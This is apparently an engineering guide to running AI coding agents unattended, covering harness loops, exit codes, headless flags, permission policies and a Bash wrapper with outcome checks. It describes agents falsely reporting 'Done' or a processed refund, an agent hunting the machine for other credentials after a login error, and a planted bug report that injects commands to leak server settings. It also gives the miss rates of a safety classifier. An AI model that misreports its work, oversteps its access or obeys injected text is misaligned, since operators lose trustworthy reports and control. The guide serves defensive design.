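# Designing unattended AI agent runs so that failures surface rather than stall

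## How an unattended agent run works and how it can fail

In software work, an AI agent is a language model connected to a program that lets it act, for example by reading files, running commands or changing a database, one action after another until it stops. In an unattended run, nobody is present to answer a question, approve an action or notice that output has stopped. Teams start such runs overnight, on a schedule, or in response to an event such as a new bug report. In June 2026, the code-hosting company GitHub opened a public preview of GitHub Agentic Workflows, a service for running agents unattended (GitHub, 2026). The uses suggested in its documentation include sorting incoming bug reports, writing daily status reports, and investigating failed tests and proposing fixes.

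A person watching an agent run corrects many faults without thinking of them as faults. They press "y" at an installer's prompt, notice that a file has not changed, or tell the agent to look again. In an unattended run, code, settings or a later reader must do this instead. If none of them does, a failure can stay hidden for a long time.

### The loop

A language model on its own only produces text. The program around it, which turns that text into actions, is the harness. Its basic cycle has four steps:

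1. The harness sends the model a request containing its instructions, the task, a description of the available tools and the history of the run so far. All this text together is the context.
2. The model replies, either with a tool call, which is a request that the harness run a particular tool (execute this command, read that file), or with a message alone.
3. After a tool call, the harness runs the tool, adds the tool result (the text or data that came back) to the context, and returns to step 1 with a longer request.
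4. After a reply without a tool call, the loop ends and the harness hands over the message as the final answer.

Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, illustrates the cycle with a request to fix the failing tests in one file. The model first calls a tool to run the tests, and three fail. It reads the source and test files, edits the source and reruns the tests, and all three pass. Its next reply reports the fix in one sentence and contains no tool call, so the loop stops.

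The loop therefore stops based on the form of the model's reply. None of the four steps checks whether the files or the database have reached the state that the task called for. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an account of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, Bolin (2026) notes that the closing message marks the end of the work, while the main output is often the code that the agent changed on the machine. The message can be wrong about the state of that code. Bolin also notes that the closing message may be a question for the user. A user at the keyboard can simply answer it, but in an unattended run the loop ends normally and the question is left as the last line of a log.

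*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) sets out thirty of the choices involved in building a harness. Several matter especially when nobody is watching: how long to wait for a model provider that has gone silent, which tool calls may run without approval, what to send the model when a tool returns nothing, and what to record as the reason a run ended. A model can take an empty result for a failure, so one of Joshi's options is to replace it with a sentence such as "(completed with no output)". If the harness doesn't record why a run ended, a run that finished and a run that died look the same afterwards. Joshi drew the list mostly from building one harness, Crewroom, and from informal observation of ten others. Crewroom met 11 of the 30 items on the resulting checklist and missed 14, with 5 untested. The catalogue is therefore more useful as a list of things to check than as a description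 of how harnesses generally behave.

### Streams and exit statuses

The harness and most of the tools it runs are ordinary programs, and they communicate with whatever started them through conventions much older than language models. The Open Group's POSIX standard for Unix-like operating systems defines three streams that a program has when it starts.

Standard input is the stream a program usually reads its main data from. Many programs also use it to read replies to prompts like "Continue? (y/n)". Whoever sets up an unattended run therefore has to decide whether to connect standard input to a file, a closed connection, or a terminal where nobody types.

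Standard output carries the program's main product, such as a list of test results. Standard error is a second stream, intended for diagnostic messages. Separating the two lets a script save results to a file without warnings mixed in, but a script that keeps only standard output loses the warnings.

When a program ends, it returns a number called its exit status. By convention, 0 means success and any other number, usually 1, means failure. GNU's *Exit status* lists fourteen common programs that depart from this convention. For instance, the `test` command returns 1 when a condition is merely false.

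An agent run has exit statuses at two levels. If a test command returns 1, the harness can include that number in the tool result, and the model can respond to it. The harness also returns its own, outer exit status to the scheduler or script that started it. A run can have an outer status of 0 even if a test suite failed twenty times along the way, which is fine because failing tests are often what the agent is there to work on. For Claude Code, Anthropic documents an outer status of 0 on success and a non-zero status when the run fails, so that scripts can act on the difference.

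### A nightly job and five ways it can end

Suppose a small software team schedules a job for two o'clock every morning. The harness starts on a server with a copy of the team's repository, which holds its code and change history. The agent's task is to read the bug reports received since the previous night, run the repository's tests, fix one fault and open a pull request, which is a proposed change to the main code. A maintainer, who starts work at nine, reviews the change before it is merged.

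When the overnight run goes well, the agent finds a report that matches a failing test, fixes the function, reruns the tests, uploads the change and opens the pull request. The harness exits with status 0. The maintainer learns the result at nine, which is soon enough.

On another night, the credential that gives the harness access to the model has expired. The harness prints an error and exits with a non-zero status, the scheduler marks the job as failed, and an email goes out. This is the best way for a run to fail, because somebody can know within minutes that the job failed and why. But the email goes out only if the team has connected the status to an alert. And if a wrapper script runs another command after the harness, such as a clean-up, and returns that command's status instead, the scheduler receives a 0. This is a silent failure, meaning that an error signal existed but never reached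 anyone or anything that could act on it.

A stall is harder to notice because it produces no exit status, error or closing message. Corepack, a helper for JavaScript projects, asks for confirmation before it downloads the package manager pnpm. In *RECEIPT*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found agents waiting at this question in public records of agent runs. The harness can cause the same problem with a permission prompt, which asks a person to approve an action before it runs. Joshi observes that with nobody there, the prompt waits for ever. The maintainer's only sign of a stall is that no pull request has appeared by nine, which also happens on nights without fixable bugs. If the whole job has a time limit and exits with a non-zero status when the limit expires, the stall becomes a failure that sends an email.

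On the fourth night, the harness exits with status 0 and the closing message reports a fix, as on the first night, but the work is missing. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a very similar real session. An agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded a branch (a separate line of changes) and reported "Done". However, it had sent the branch to the main repository, while the pull request followed a branch in a contributor's own copy, so the pull request had not changed. A user who was present saw that the page still showed conflicts and questioned the report. The agent eventually found the mistake and delivered the work to the right place.

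At two in the morning, no user is there to catch the error. The maintainer may notice it on opening the pull request, or may read "Done" and move on. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) reports errors that went unnoticed for 13 hours to 60 days in one system of about 40 scheduled jobs, where a person looking at the output made roughly 70% of the discoveries.

On the fifth night, one of the new bug reports comes from an attacker. It describes a plausible fault, then tells the agent to run a command that collects the server's settings and post the output as a comment before fixing the fault. This is prompt injection, in which someone puts text in material the agent reads to make it follow their instructions. The attack is possible because the bug report arrives as a tool result, in the same context as the maintainer's task, and the model has to tell from the text which instructions to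 follow. If the agent obeys, it may still fix the fault and open a good pull request. The attacker knows at once that the attack worked, but the team finds out only if someone reads the comment or the log, or if the attacker uses a stolen credential.

One defence is to restrict what the agent reads. GitHub Next's *Agentic Workflows* describes a filter that selects which items an agent sees based on their authors' relationship to the repository and how the items have been vetted. For the nightly job, a strict filter would remove much of what the agent is meant to read, because bug reports tend to come from strangers.

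The other defence is to restrict what the agent can do. A sandbox uses the operating system, a container or a virtual machine to limit what the agent's commands can read, write and reach. GitHub runs its agents in containers behind a firewall, with read-only access by default, and permits only the kinds of write action that the workflow's author has declared. A sandbox may not cover every tool the agent uses. Bolin explains that the Codex sandbox applies only to Codex's own command-running tool. Tools from a tool server, a separate program that usually communicates over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), have to enforce their own limits.

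### Ended, reported, done

Whether the process ended, whether the agent reported success, and whether the task is done are three separate questions. Their answers can differ when a run goes badly, but people easily take one for another because all three answers are yes when a run goes well.

| Ending | Did the process end? | Did the agent say it succeeded? | Is the task done? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished | Yes, status 0 | Yes | Yes |
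| Failed with a signal | Yes, non-zero status | No | No |
| Stalled | Not before a time limit | No | No, or only in part |
| Ended cleanly without the work | Yes, status 0 | Usually | No |
| Diverted by planted text | Usually, status 0 | Usually | Perhaps, and the attacker's task as well |

The same separation applies to a single tool call. In *RECEIPT*, Yang and colleagues distinguish what the process does, what the harness records and what the agent reports. They call it a false return when a call returns status 0 although the requested action never happened. For example, the command `rm -i` asks before deleting a file, but if its input is closed, it leaves the file in place and returns 0. An agent that trusts the 0 may then report the file as deleted. That report is a false success, a claim of completion that the final state contradicts.

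An agent can also report false success when no tool result has misled it. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) gives the example of an airline agent that tells a customer that a refund has been processed when the database has no record of it. Advani contrasts this with honest failure, in which the agent admits that it could not do the task or passes it to a person. In the nightly job, the message "I could not reproduce any of these faults" contains no tool call, so it ends the loop just as "Done" does. A scheduler that checks only for a clean exit cannot distinguish the two, but a maintainer who reads the message can, provided it is true.

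To answer the third question, the maintainer needs an outcome check, which is a test of the final state run by code outside the agent. Here a short script could fetch the pull request from the hosting service, confirm that it contains the new change, copy that version into a clean directory and run the tests there, including the one that used to fail. If any step fails, the script exits with a non-zero status and the maintainer gets the email.

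What the script catches depends on what it examines. In the session that ended in a mistaken "Done", the 225 tests had passed, so a check that ran only the tests would have approved a delivery that never took place. Even a good outcome check would miss the diverted run, because the fix may be genuine and the pull request correct while someone else already has the server's credentials. To detect that, the team needs a record of everything else the run did.

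Different questions about these failures require different kinds of evidence. Product documentation describes how a vendor intends a program to behave, often in a particular version, but cannot establish that it behaves that way on a given night. Direct tests can show what a program actually does. For *RECEIPT*, Yang and colleagues ran 158 command invocations that normally prompt for input and recorded what each did without a reply, though such a catalogue does not show how often failures occur in everyday work. Case reports, such as Wu's on 22 incidents from one system, show how a failure stayed hidden and who found it, but they cannot include failures that nobody has found yet. Measuring how often failures occur requires run records. Advani sorted 1,730 failed customer-service runs by what the agent claimed at the end, and the resulting frequencies are specific to those tasks and models.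 Controlled experiments can test whether a remedy works. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) made tools return wrong numbers with a success code and compared safeguards on the same tasks; their results are most reliable for the faults they planted. Attack studies can prove that a planted instruction succeeds against a particular setup, but a low success rate is weaker evidence of safety because it covers only the attacks the researchers tried.

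## Product documentation: output, exit codes and startup errors

A script that runs an agent unattended can check the result using the text on stdout and stderr, the exit code, and any changes the agent made. Claude Code has a mode for such runs, started with the `-p` flag, and Codex has the `codex exec` command. Google's Gemini CLI and Amazon's Kiro CLI have similar modes, which both vendors call headless.

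The details change quickly, so a claim about a flag is only useful with a version or date. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.204 to v2.1.205 Major Updates* (2026) appeared in July 2026, and by 3 December Releasebot's *Anthropic Release Notes* (2026) listed version 2.1.335.

### Text, JSON and event streams

By default, Claude Code and Codex both print the agent's final message as plain text on standard output. Codex sends its progress to standard error, according to OpenAI's *Non-interactive mode* (June 2026), so a script that saves standard output gets only the answer. Claude Code reports an invalid flag on standard error before the run starts, but according to Anthropic, it prints failures during the run, such as failed authentication, on standard output as the result. If a run fails this way, a job that saves the output as `release-notes.md` will publish the error message as release notes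 unless it checks the exit status first.

A pipe can hide that status. One of OpenAI's examples passes the output of `codex exec` to `tee`, a command that saves text to a file while displaying it. A pipeline normally returns the exit status of its last command, so the script would receive 0 from `tee` even if Codex had failed. In Bash, `set -o pipefail` fixes this.

A script also can't reliably tell from plain text whether it has received an answer or a failure message. JSON, a text format that stores data in named fields, partly solves this problem. With `--output-format json`, Claude Code returns one object containing the result, a session ID and an estimated cost. Gemini CLI's *Headless mode reference* (August 2026) describes a similar object with the answer in `response` and, if the request failed, details in `error`.

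All four products can also print a stream of events during a run, with one JSON object per line. If a run dies halfway, a stream is more useful than a single object because the lines already written show how far it got. In Claude Code's stream, an early `system/init` event lists the tools and tool servers, and a `result` message reports how the run ended. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* mentions that a few system events can follow the `result` message, although Anthropic also describes it as the last line. A script should therefore search for the line whose type is `result` and treat its absence as a failure. Since version 2.1.214, Claude Code has waited up to 30 seconds for a slow reader before exiting. Earlier versions waited only about two seconds, which could cut off the end of a large response.

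Codex's `--json` flag produces events such as `turn.started`, `turn.completed`, `turn.failed` and `error`. OpenAI lists the last two without defining them. *Codex CLI Exit Codes and Error Handling* (Vaughan, 2026), an independent guide, describes `turn.failed` as a failed turn with the reason attached and `error` as an unrecoverable fault in the stream. In Gemini CLI, an `error` event may be only a non-fatal warning. A script that aborts on every `error` event would be reasonable for Codex but too strict for Gemini CLI.

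Kiro gives the most detail about a failure. From version 3.5.0, a failed run on its V3 engine ends with a `runError` record, according to Kiro's *Headless mode* (November 2026). The record includes the stage where the run failed and sometimes the backend's error type, such as throttling. A script can use the record to tell a busy service from a wrong model name.

### Answers that must fit a schema

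A script that needs particular facts from the final message can supply a JSON Schema, a standard description of the fields a JSON document may contain and their types. Claude Code accepts a schema through `--json-schema` and puts the answer in a field named `structured_output`. Codex accepts a schema file through `--output-schema`. According to Anthropic's *Get structured output from agents* (June 2026), if the model's answer does not match the schema, the harness prompts the model again, and after too many failed attempts the run ends with the error `error_max_structured_output_retries`.

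Anthropic warns that even with a valid schema, a run can end with the result type `success` but no structured output, for example because the model declined the request or because no answer could satisfy the schema. It advises treating this as a failure.

An answer that passes schema validation can still be false, because validation checks only its form. The number 225 is a valid integer in a `tests_passed` field whether or not anybody ran the tests. The agent that uploaded its work to the wrong branch and reported "Done" could have filled in a schema without a formatting error. Claude Code's check of form is also incomplete, because it accepts the `format` keyword, which can mark a field as an email address, but does not enforce it.

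A badly designed schema can make matters worse. Suppose the nightly job's schema requires a pull request number and offers no other way to answer. On a night when the agent cannot reproduce any fault, it can comply only by giving a number that is old or invented. If it refuses to do that, the run ends with a formatting error and the useful message, that no fault could be reproduced, is lost. Anthropic recommends making fields optional when the information may be missing. That helps, but a missing number could still mean either that the agent failed or that it forgot to include it. An explicit status settles the question:

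```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "status": { "enum": ["done", "not_done", "cannot_determine"] },
    "reason": { "type": "string" },
    "pull_request": { "type": "integer" }
  },
  "required": ["status", "reason"]
}
```

For example, the agent would choose `cannot_determine` if it had written a fix but the test database was down. Without that value, it would have to make one of two claims it had no grounds for. The schema lets the agent answer honestly, but the outcome check still has to establish whether `done` is true.

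### Exit status

Anthropic's documentation says Claude Code exits with a non-zero status when it reaches a limit on turns or spending, when an API error interrupts the loop, or when it runs out of attempts to satisfy a schema, among other failures. If another program stops the run with SIGTERM, the standard termination signal, the exit code is 143 (by Unix convention, 128 plus the signal's number, 15). In that case, Claude Code stops any command still running but records no result for the unfinished turn, so a script that handles 143 should not depend on a `result` message.

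A run that ends in a refusal probably exits with 0, though Anthropic does not state this outright. A declined request can still produce a result marked `success`, and Anthropic promises a non-zero status only for errors. Anthropic's *Handling stop reasons* (March 2026) recommends checking the `stop_reason` field of the `result` message for the value `refusal`. The same field can contain `max_tokens`, which means that the model reached its output limit and the closing message may be cut off.

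A run can also exit with 0 when its task is unfinished, as with the agent that could not reproduce any of the reported faults, or an agent that gave up because the harness denied it permission to run the tests.

OpenAI's page does not list exit codes for `codex exec`, and neither does OpenAI's reference for the command's flags (May 2026). Unofficial sources disagree. Mintlify's *Non-interactive mode* lists codes 0 to 4 and 130, while Vaughan mentions an exit code 5. It is safest to treat any non-zero status from Codex as a failure, whatever the number, and to require a `turn.completed` event before counting a run as successful.

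Gemini CLI and Kiro have official exit code tables. Those in Kiro's *Exit codes* (November 2026) include a warning that Kiro can discover that a requested agent is missing after the turn has started, when its default agent may already have called tools. This matters for retries because a run that exits with a non-zero status may already have taken actions.

| Product | Documented exit codes | If a tool server does not start |
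|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 0 success; non-zero failure; 143 after SIGTERM | Skips an invalid entry and continues |
| Codex | No official table for `codex exec` | Exits with an error if the server is marked as required |
| Gemini CLI | 0 success; 1 general or API error; 42 invalid input; 53 turn limit | No rule in the headless reference |
| Kiro CLI | 0 success; 1 general failure; 3 tool server failure; 4 requested agent not found | Logs a warning and continues, unless the script passes `--require-mcp-startup` |

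### Limits on turns, money and time

Claude Code sets no limit on turns or spending by default. `--max-turns` limits the number of rounds in which the model calls tools. A limit that is too low can stop a run partway through its task. In Anthropic's example of an agent fixing failing tests, a limit of two would end the run after the agent had read the files but before it edited anything.

The `--max-budget-usd` flag stops a run when its estimated cost reaches a chosen amount. The estimate can differ from the bill, and Anthropic's *CLI reference* (November 2026) advises leaving headroom because spending can pass the cap. Spending from earlier runs does not count toward the cap when a conversation is resumed, so a script that keeps resuming a failed run gets a new budget each time. OpenAI's reference lists no flag for `codex exec` that limits turns or spending.

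Neither limit stops a stall, because a command waiting at a prompt uses no turns and costs nothing. The script therefore needs its own time limit. Kiro has a built-in time limit for workflows still running when the agent finishes, but it silently replaces an invalid value (zero or a number above the maximum) with the default of six hours, which can defeat the limit's purpose.

### Tools and settings at startup

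An agent that starts without one of its tools may still produce a plausible answer. If the nightly job gets its bug reports from a tool server and that server is missing, the agent may find a failing test by itself, fix it and never mention that it read no reports.

According to its documentation, Claude Code can start a run without some of its tool servers and still exit cleanly. It skips any invalid server entry passed with `--mcp-config`, such as one that gives an address but no connection type, and continues the run. Since version 2.1.219, it prints a warning on standard error when a person runs the command in a terminal. When a scheduler or script captures standard error, Claude Code prints no warning and records the problem only in the `mcp_server_errors` field of the `system/init` event, so a script that doesn't read that field will miss the problem.

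A team using Codex can mark a server with `required = true` in the configuration. If that server fails to start, `codex exec` exits with an error instead of continuing without it. OpenAI's *非交互模式*, the Chinese edition of the same page, still gave this rule in September 2026. Kiro has a similar option, `--require-mcp-startup`.

A run can also load something nobody intended. By default, `claude -p` loads what an interactive session would, including project instructions, plugins, tool servers and hooks, which are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at certain points. It runs the hooks and connects to the servers configured in a project's files even if nobody has marked the folder as trusted, because no one is there to answer the trust question. A commit to the repository can therefore change how the nightly job's harness behaves.

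The `--bare` flag turns this automatic loading off. Claude Code then starts with tools for running commands and for reading and editing files, and the script supplies anything else explicitly. Anthropic recommends the flag for scripts and plans to make it the default for `-p`. However, a bare run skips the project's `CLAUDE.md` instructions and any hooks the team relied on to block dangerous commands. It also ignores subscription logins, so a job that uses Anthropic's API directly needs an API key. A team that only wants to control the tool servers can use `--strict-mcp-config`, which ignores every server except those passed with `--mcp-config`.

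The `--ignore-user-config` flag in Codex skips the user's main configuration file, which also defines Codex's tool servers. A script that uses the flag may therefore lose both a server and the `required` setting that would have revealed the loss.

### Work still running at the end

An agent can start a command in the background and carry on. If it starts a slow test suite this way, it may write its closing message before the tests finish.

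Claude Code ends background shell commands about five seconds after it has returned its final result and its standard input has closed. Before version 2.1.163, according to Anthropic, a background process that never ended could keep the run open indefinitely. The change removed one cause of stalls, but Claude Code now also stops a ten-minute test suite that is still running when the five seconds are up, possibly after the agent has reported that the tests are running.

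Claude Code waits longer for subagents, which are agents that the main agent starts to handle part of the task, because their results belong in the final output. After ten minutes of continuous idle time, it stops them and discards any partial result. A script can change this limit with the environment variable `CLAUDE_CODE_PRINT_BG_WAIT_CEILING_MS`, where 0 means no limit. Anthropic does not specify whether discarding a result changes the exit status. Kiro specifies that a workflow run that reaches the time limit reports the workflow as incomplete, not as a plain success.

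### What the documentation leaves out

Documentation can leave out important failure behaviour, as it did for Claude Code's `--json-schema` flag. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Run Claude Code programmatically* explained how to use the flag but didn't warn that Claude Code silently ignored invalid schemas and returned ordinary text. A reader could learn this only by trying an invalid schema. Claude Code also treated every schema containing the `format` keyword as invalid, so a team could trigger the fault with a valid schema. Version 2.1.205 fixed both problems, and Anthropic's current page describes the old behaviour.

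The documentation also does not say how often a tool server fails to start, a model refuses a routine task, or a closing message is wrong. Script authors can allow for this by relying on several signals at once, so that an undocumented gap in one of them does not lead the script to misjudge a run.

### A wrapper for the nightly job

The following Bash script applies this to the nightly job with Claude Code. It assumes version 2.1.259 or later, an API key in the environment, and three small programs the team wrote: `alert` sends an email, `check-pr` is the outcome check, and `heartbeat` contacts a monitoring service on another machine. The tool server that supplies bug reports is named `tracker`. The script uses `jq` to read JSON.

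```bash
#!/usr/bin/env bash
set -uo pipefail
base=/srv/nightly
out=$(mktemp -d "$base/logs/run.XXXXXX") || exit 1
started=$(date -u +%Y-%m-%dT%H:%M:%SZ)

fail() { "$base/alert" "Nightly agent: $1. Logs: $out"; exit 1; }

cd "$base/repo" || fail "repository missing"

# 1. Run the agent under an outer time limit.
timeout --kill-after=60s 90m \
  claude --bare -p "$(cat "$base/task.txt")" \
    --settings "$base/settings.json" \
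    --mcp-config "$base/tracker.json" \
    --permission-prompts none \
    --max-turns 80 --max-budget-usd 10 \
    --output-format stream-json --verbose \
    --json-schema "$(cat "$base/schema.json")" \
  < /dev/null > "$out/events.jsonl" 2> "$out/stderr.txt"
status=$?

# 2. Check the exit status.
case $status in
  0) ;;
  124|137) fail "time limit reached or process killed" ;;
  143) fail "another process stopped the run" ;;
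  *) fail "Claude Code exited with status $status" ;;
esac

# 3. Confirm that the tools loaded.
jq -se 'map(select(.type == "system" and .subtype == "init"))
  | first
  | ((.mcp_server_errors // []) | length == 0)
    and any(.mcp_servers[];
            .name == "tracker" and .status == "connected")' \
  "$out/events.jsonl" > /dev/null || fail "bug tracker did not load"

# 4. Find the result and check that it contains an answer.
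jq -s 'map(select(.type == "result")) | last' \
  "$out/events.jsonl" > "$out/result.json" || fail "unreadable output"
jq -e '.subtype == "success" and .stop_reason != "refusal"
  and .structured_output != null' \
  "$out/result.json" > /dev/null || fail "no valid answer"

answer=$(jq -r '.structured_output.status' "$out/result.json")
reason=$(jq -r '.structured_output.reason' "$out/result.json")
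[ "$answer" = "done" ] || fail "agent reported $answer: $reason"

# 5. Test the pull request itself.
pr=$(jq -r '.structured_output.pull_request // empty' "$out/result.json")
[ -n "$pr" ] || fail "no pull request number"
timeout 20m "$base/check-pr" "$pr" "$started" \
  > "$out/check.txt" 2>&1 || fail "pull request $pr failed its check"

# 6. Tell the monitoring service that everything passed.
"$base/heartbeat"
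```

After 90 minutes, `timeout` sends SIGTERM to Claude Code and returns 124 to the script instead of Claude Code's own 143. If the process is still running a minute later, `timeout` kills it and the status is 137. Connecting standard input to `/dev/null` gives the harness an immediate end of input, which also prevents an open input from delaying the clean-up of background commands.

The script uses the event stream because it needs the `system/init` event. Anthropic's examples pair `--json-schema` with the single-object format, so the team should confirm that the flag also works with the event stream on its installed version. The tool check can also raise a false alarm, because Claude Code may list a server as `pending` if it has a stored copy of the server's tool list and will connect later. The check runs only after the agent has finished, but a longer program could read the stream as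 it arrives and stop the run before it spends any money.

`check-pr` follows the steps of the earlier example. It uses the start time to reject an older pull request that the agent named by mistake. The agent must not be able to edit this program. The tests execute code that the agent wrote, so they should run without the team's credentials.

As written, an accurate `not_done` result triggers the same email as a crash. If the agent finds no fixable bugs on most nights, the maintainer will soon ignore those emails, so the team would do better to collect the `not_done` results in a daily summary.

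The last line covers a failure that the script cannot report by itself. If the server is down at two o'clock, or the alert program is broken, no email goes out, which is also what happens when the run succeeds. The monitoring service raises its own alarm if it receives no message by four.

For Codex, the first step would run `codex exec --json` with `--output-schema`, and use `-o` to save the final message in the new log directory. If the message were saved to a fixed path, the script could read the previous night's answer after a failed run. Setting `required = true` in the server's configuration would replace the tool check, and the script would check that the output has a `turn.completed` event and no `turn.failed` or `error` event.

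Before relying on either version, the team can break it deliberately by supplying an expired key, removing the connection type from the tracker's entry, replacing the agent with a command that sleeps for two hours, and giving the outcome check a pull request that lacks the fix. Each test should produce an email. The team should repeat these tests whenever it updates the harness.

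## Approving actions when nobody is there: documented rules and tests

The nightly job's wrapper starts Claude Code with `--permission-prompts none` and a settings file. Together, the flag and the file determine what happens when the agent attempts an action that normally needs a person's approval, such as pushing a branch.

If the harness asks for approval and waits, the run stalls. Joshi could determine how five harnesses handled an unanswered request, and four of them waited indefinitely. A harness can also deny the request after a timeout. In some terminal sessions, Claude Code does this when the agent tries to delete a critical directory, such as the user's home directory. It shows a prompt with a two-minute countdown and denies the deletion if nobody answers. A timeout ends the stall, but a team that knows nobody will be there can decide how to handle such requests before the run starts.

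### Four policies

The strictest policy is to refuse every action that would have prompted for approval. It suits a job that only reads, such as one that summarises the day's changes, because the agent rarely needs to do anything else. It would keep the nightly job from doing its work, because the agent could read the source code but not edit it.

An allow list adds named exceptions. It works best when a job needs the same few commands every night. For the nightly job, the list might contain file edits, `npm test`, `git commit`, `git push` and the command that opens a pull request. It would also need `git add`, which is easy to overlook. Without that entry, the harness stops the agent from staging files.

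Software that draws up such lists makes the same mistake. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) compared two models that choose a task's permissions in advance. RoBERTa-large, a small language model trained for the purpose, withheld at least one necessary permission in 21% of tasks. Claude Haiku, given a few examples, did so in 11%, but it granted permissions more freely, which left more risk. In an unattended run, each missing permission can make the task fail.

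Permission rules also can't express every rule a team might want, because they match only the text of a command, a path or a domain. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compared security rules written in `CLAUDE.md` files with Claude Code's built-in controls. A classifier estimated that the controls could enforce 16.6% of the written rules, but human reviewers confirmed only about 35% of the matches it found, so the estimate was too high. "Never commit secrets", for example, depends on what a commit contains, which permission rules can't check. An allowed command can also do more than its name suggests. `npm test` runs whatever is in the test files, which the nightly agent may edit.

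A third policy is to have a second model, the classifier, judge each action as it comes up. This suits long tasks whose commands nobody can list in advance. A classifier can consider an action's purpose as well as its wording, but it will sometimes block harmless actions and allow harmful ones.

Finally, a team can allow every action and rely on a sandbox to limit the damage. This works best in a disposable container that holds nothing worth stealing or destroying, such as one used to test a risky upgrade. The nightly job is a poorer fit because it needs a credential that can push to the repository, so the sandbox would also allow a bad push.

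### The settings in Claude Code and Codex

Since version 2.1.302, a `claude -p` run starts in Manual mode if no mode is chosen. In Manual mode, Claude Code allows little beyond reading unless a rule or a program approves the call. Some earlier versions could start in auto mode instead, so a script should set its mode explicitly. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends `dontAsk` for locked-down scripts. In this mode, Claude Code runs read-only actions and anything on the allow list, and denies every other call that would otherwise prompt for approval. It also denies the tool for asking the user a question, even if the allow list includes it.

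The `--permission-prompts none` flag, which Anthropic added on 2 September 2026, works alongside a permission mode. Claude Code first applies the rules and the mode, then denies any request that would still need a person's answer. The model receives the denial with a notice that no approver is available and an instruction against trying again, and then carries on with the task. The final `result` message lists the denials in its `permission_denials` field.

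The flag matters most when another program answers permission requests, because without it the run waits for that program. In a plain `-p` run, Claude Code denies the requests even without the flag, and Anthropic says the flag also adds an instruction not to retry. On 6 November, Anthropic added a similar setting, `permissions.denyInsteadOfPrompting`, for terminal sessions left running overnight.

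The `--dangerously-skip-permissions` flag makes Claude Code allow almost every call without prompting. Deny rules still apply, and in a `-p` run Claude Code denies the few calls that would still raise a prompt.

Codex has separate settings for when it asks for approval and what its commands can access. The `--ask-for-approval` setting can be `untrusted`, `on-request` or `never`, and OpenAI recommends `never` for non-interactive runs. With `never`, Codex does not stall at an approval prompt, so the sandbox setting has to limit what its commands can do. That setting can be `read-only`, `workspace-write` or `danger-full-access`. Using `never` with `workspace-write` is far safer than using it with `danger-full-access`. A separate flag, `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox`, removes both the approval prompts and the sandbox, and OpenAI reserves it for environments isolated by other means.

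Teams can also write rule files for Codex. The preview command `codex execpolicy check` reports whether the rules would allow a given command, block it or raise a prompt, so a team can find the prompts during the day.

### Presence can change during a session

All these settings depend on the team knowing in advance whether anyone will be present. Suppose the maintainer works with an agent until 6 p.m. and leaves the session open, and a scheduled message restarts it at 2 a.m. If the harness marked the whole session as attended when the maintainer typed the first message, the overnight work runs with the maintainer's authority.

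Joshi proposes checking on each turn whether a person is present. A turn is all the work from a message that starts the agent until the agent hands back control. It counts as watched only if a message that started it carries a mark showing that a person sent it. In any other turn, the harness immediately refuses any action that would need approval and gives the absence of a person as the reason. Joshi labels this rule "Believed" because tests of Crewroom have not confirmed it as a whole.

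Claude Code once had a fault of the kind the rule is meant to prevent. According to the release notes in NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.183*, it had been treating messages from scheduled tasks and webhooks (automatic notices from other services) as keyboard input. The fix stopped such messages from approving a pending action in auto mode, which they could apparently do before without a person's consent.

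The wording of a refusal also matters because the model reads it before choosing its next step. Joshi warns that a bare "denied" may prompt retries and workarounds. A better refusal states who or what refused (a person, a rule, the mode, a safety check, or the fact that nobody is present) and that the action was not performed. For the nightly job, it might read: "Not performed. Nobody is present to approve this push. Do not look for another way to push; finish what you can and report this." Crewroom's tests confirm that its refusals contain the required facts. Joshi leaves open whether a model will still retry the action in a different form.

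### How auto mode reaches a decision

Claude Code's auto mode puts a classifier in the place of the absent approver. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and the current documentation describe the following order:

1. Claude Code applies the team's own rules. A matching deny rule blocks the call, and a matching allow rule usually lets it run. Auto mode sets aside allow rules that are broad enough to run any code, such as `Bash(*)`, because they would bypass the classifier.
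2. It allows read-only actions and file edits inside the project, which people can review later through version control. Some files, such as the harness's own settings, do not get this automatic approval.
3. It sends almost everything else, including shell commands and web requests, to the classifier. A fast first stage answers with a single token to block or allow, and its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
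4. If the first stage flags the action, a second stage examines the same material and reasons before deciding. If it also decides to block, the agent receives a denial as the tool result, with an instruction to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results. Anthropic withholds the explanations so that they cannot sway the classifier toward a bad decision. It withholds the tool results because hostile text usually arrives in them. A separate check attaches a warning to suspicious results before the agent reads them. Withholding this information means the classifier can't verify where a detail came from. If the agent cancels a job by its number, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked the number up or invented it.

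In an unattended run, the task prompt is usually the only message from a user, so it has to contain any permission the classifier might need. Anthropic requires an approval to name both the action and what makes it dangerous. For example, "you can force-push" does not authorise overwriting a branch's history, because it doesn't say which branch. The classifier also applies prohibitions in the prompt, such as "don't push". However, the harness may drop a prohibition when it shortens a long conversation, so Anthropic advises using a deny rule for anything that must never happen.

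If the classifier returns no verdict, Claude Code denies the action. A fault in the classifier service can therefore look like a series of denials in the log, even when the agent tried nothing unusual.

### Anthropic's error rates

Anthropic measured auto mode when its classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the figures describe an older version. On 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, the two stages together wrongly blocked 0.4%, compared with 8.5% for the first stage alone.

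To measure misses, Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which an agent, trying to help with its task, went beyond what the user had authorised. In one incident of this type, an agent hit a login error and began searching the machine for other credentials. Auto mode let through 17% of the 52 actions and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data to outsiders. The first stage alone missed 6.6% and 1.8% respectively, so the second stage added to the misses in both tests. Anthropic accepted more misses in return for far fewer interruptions.

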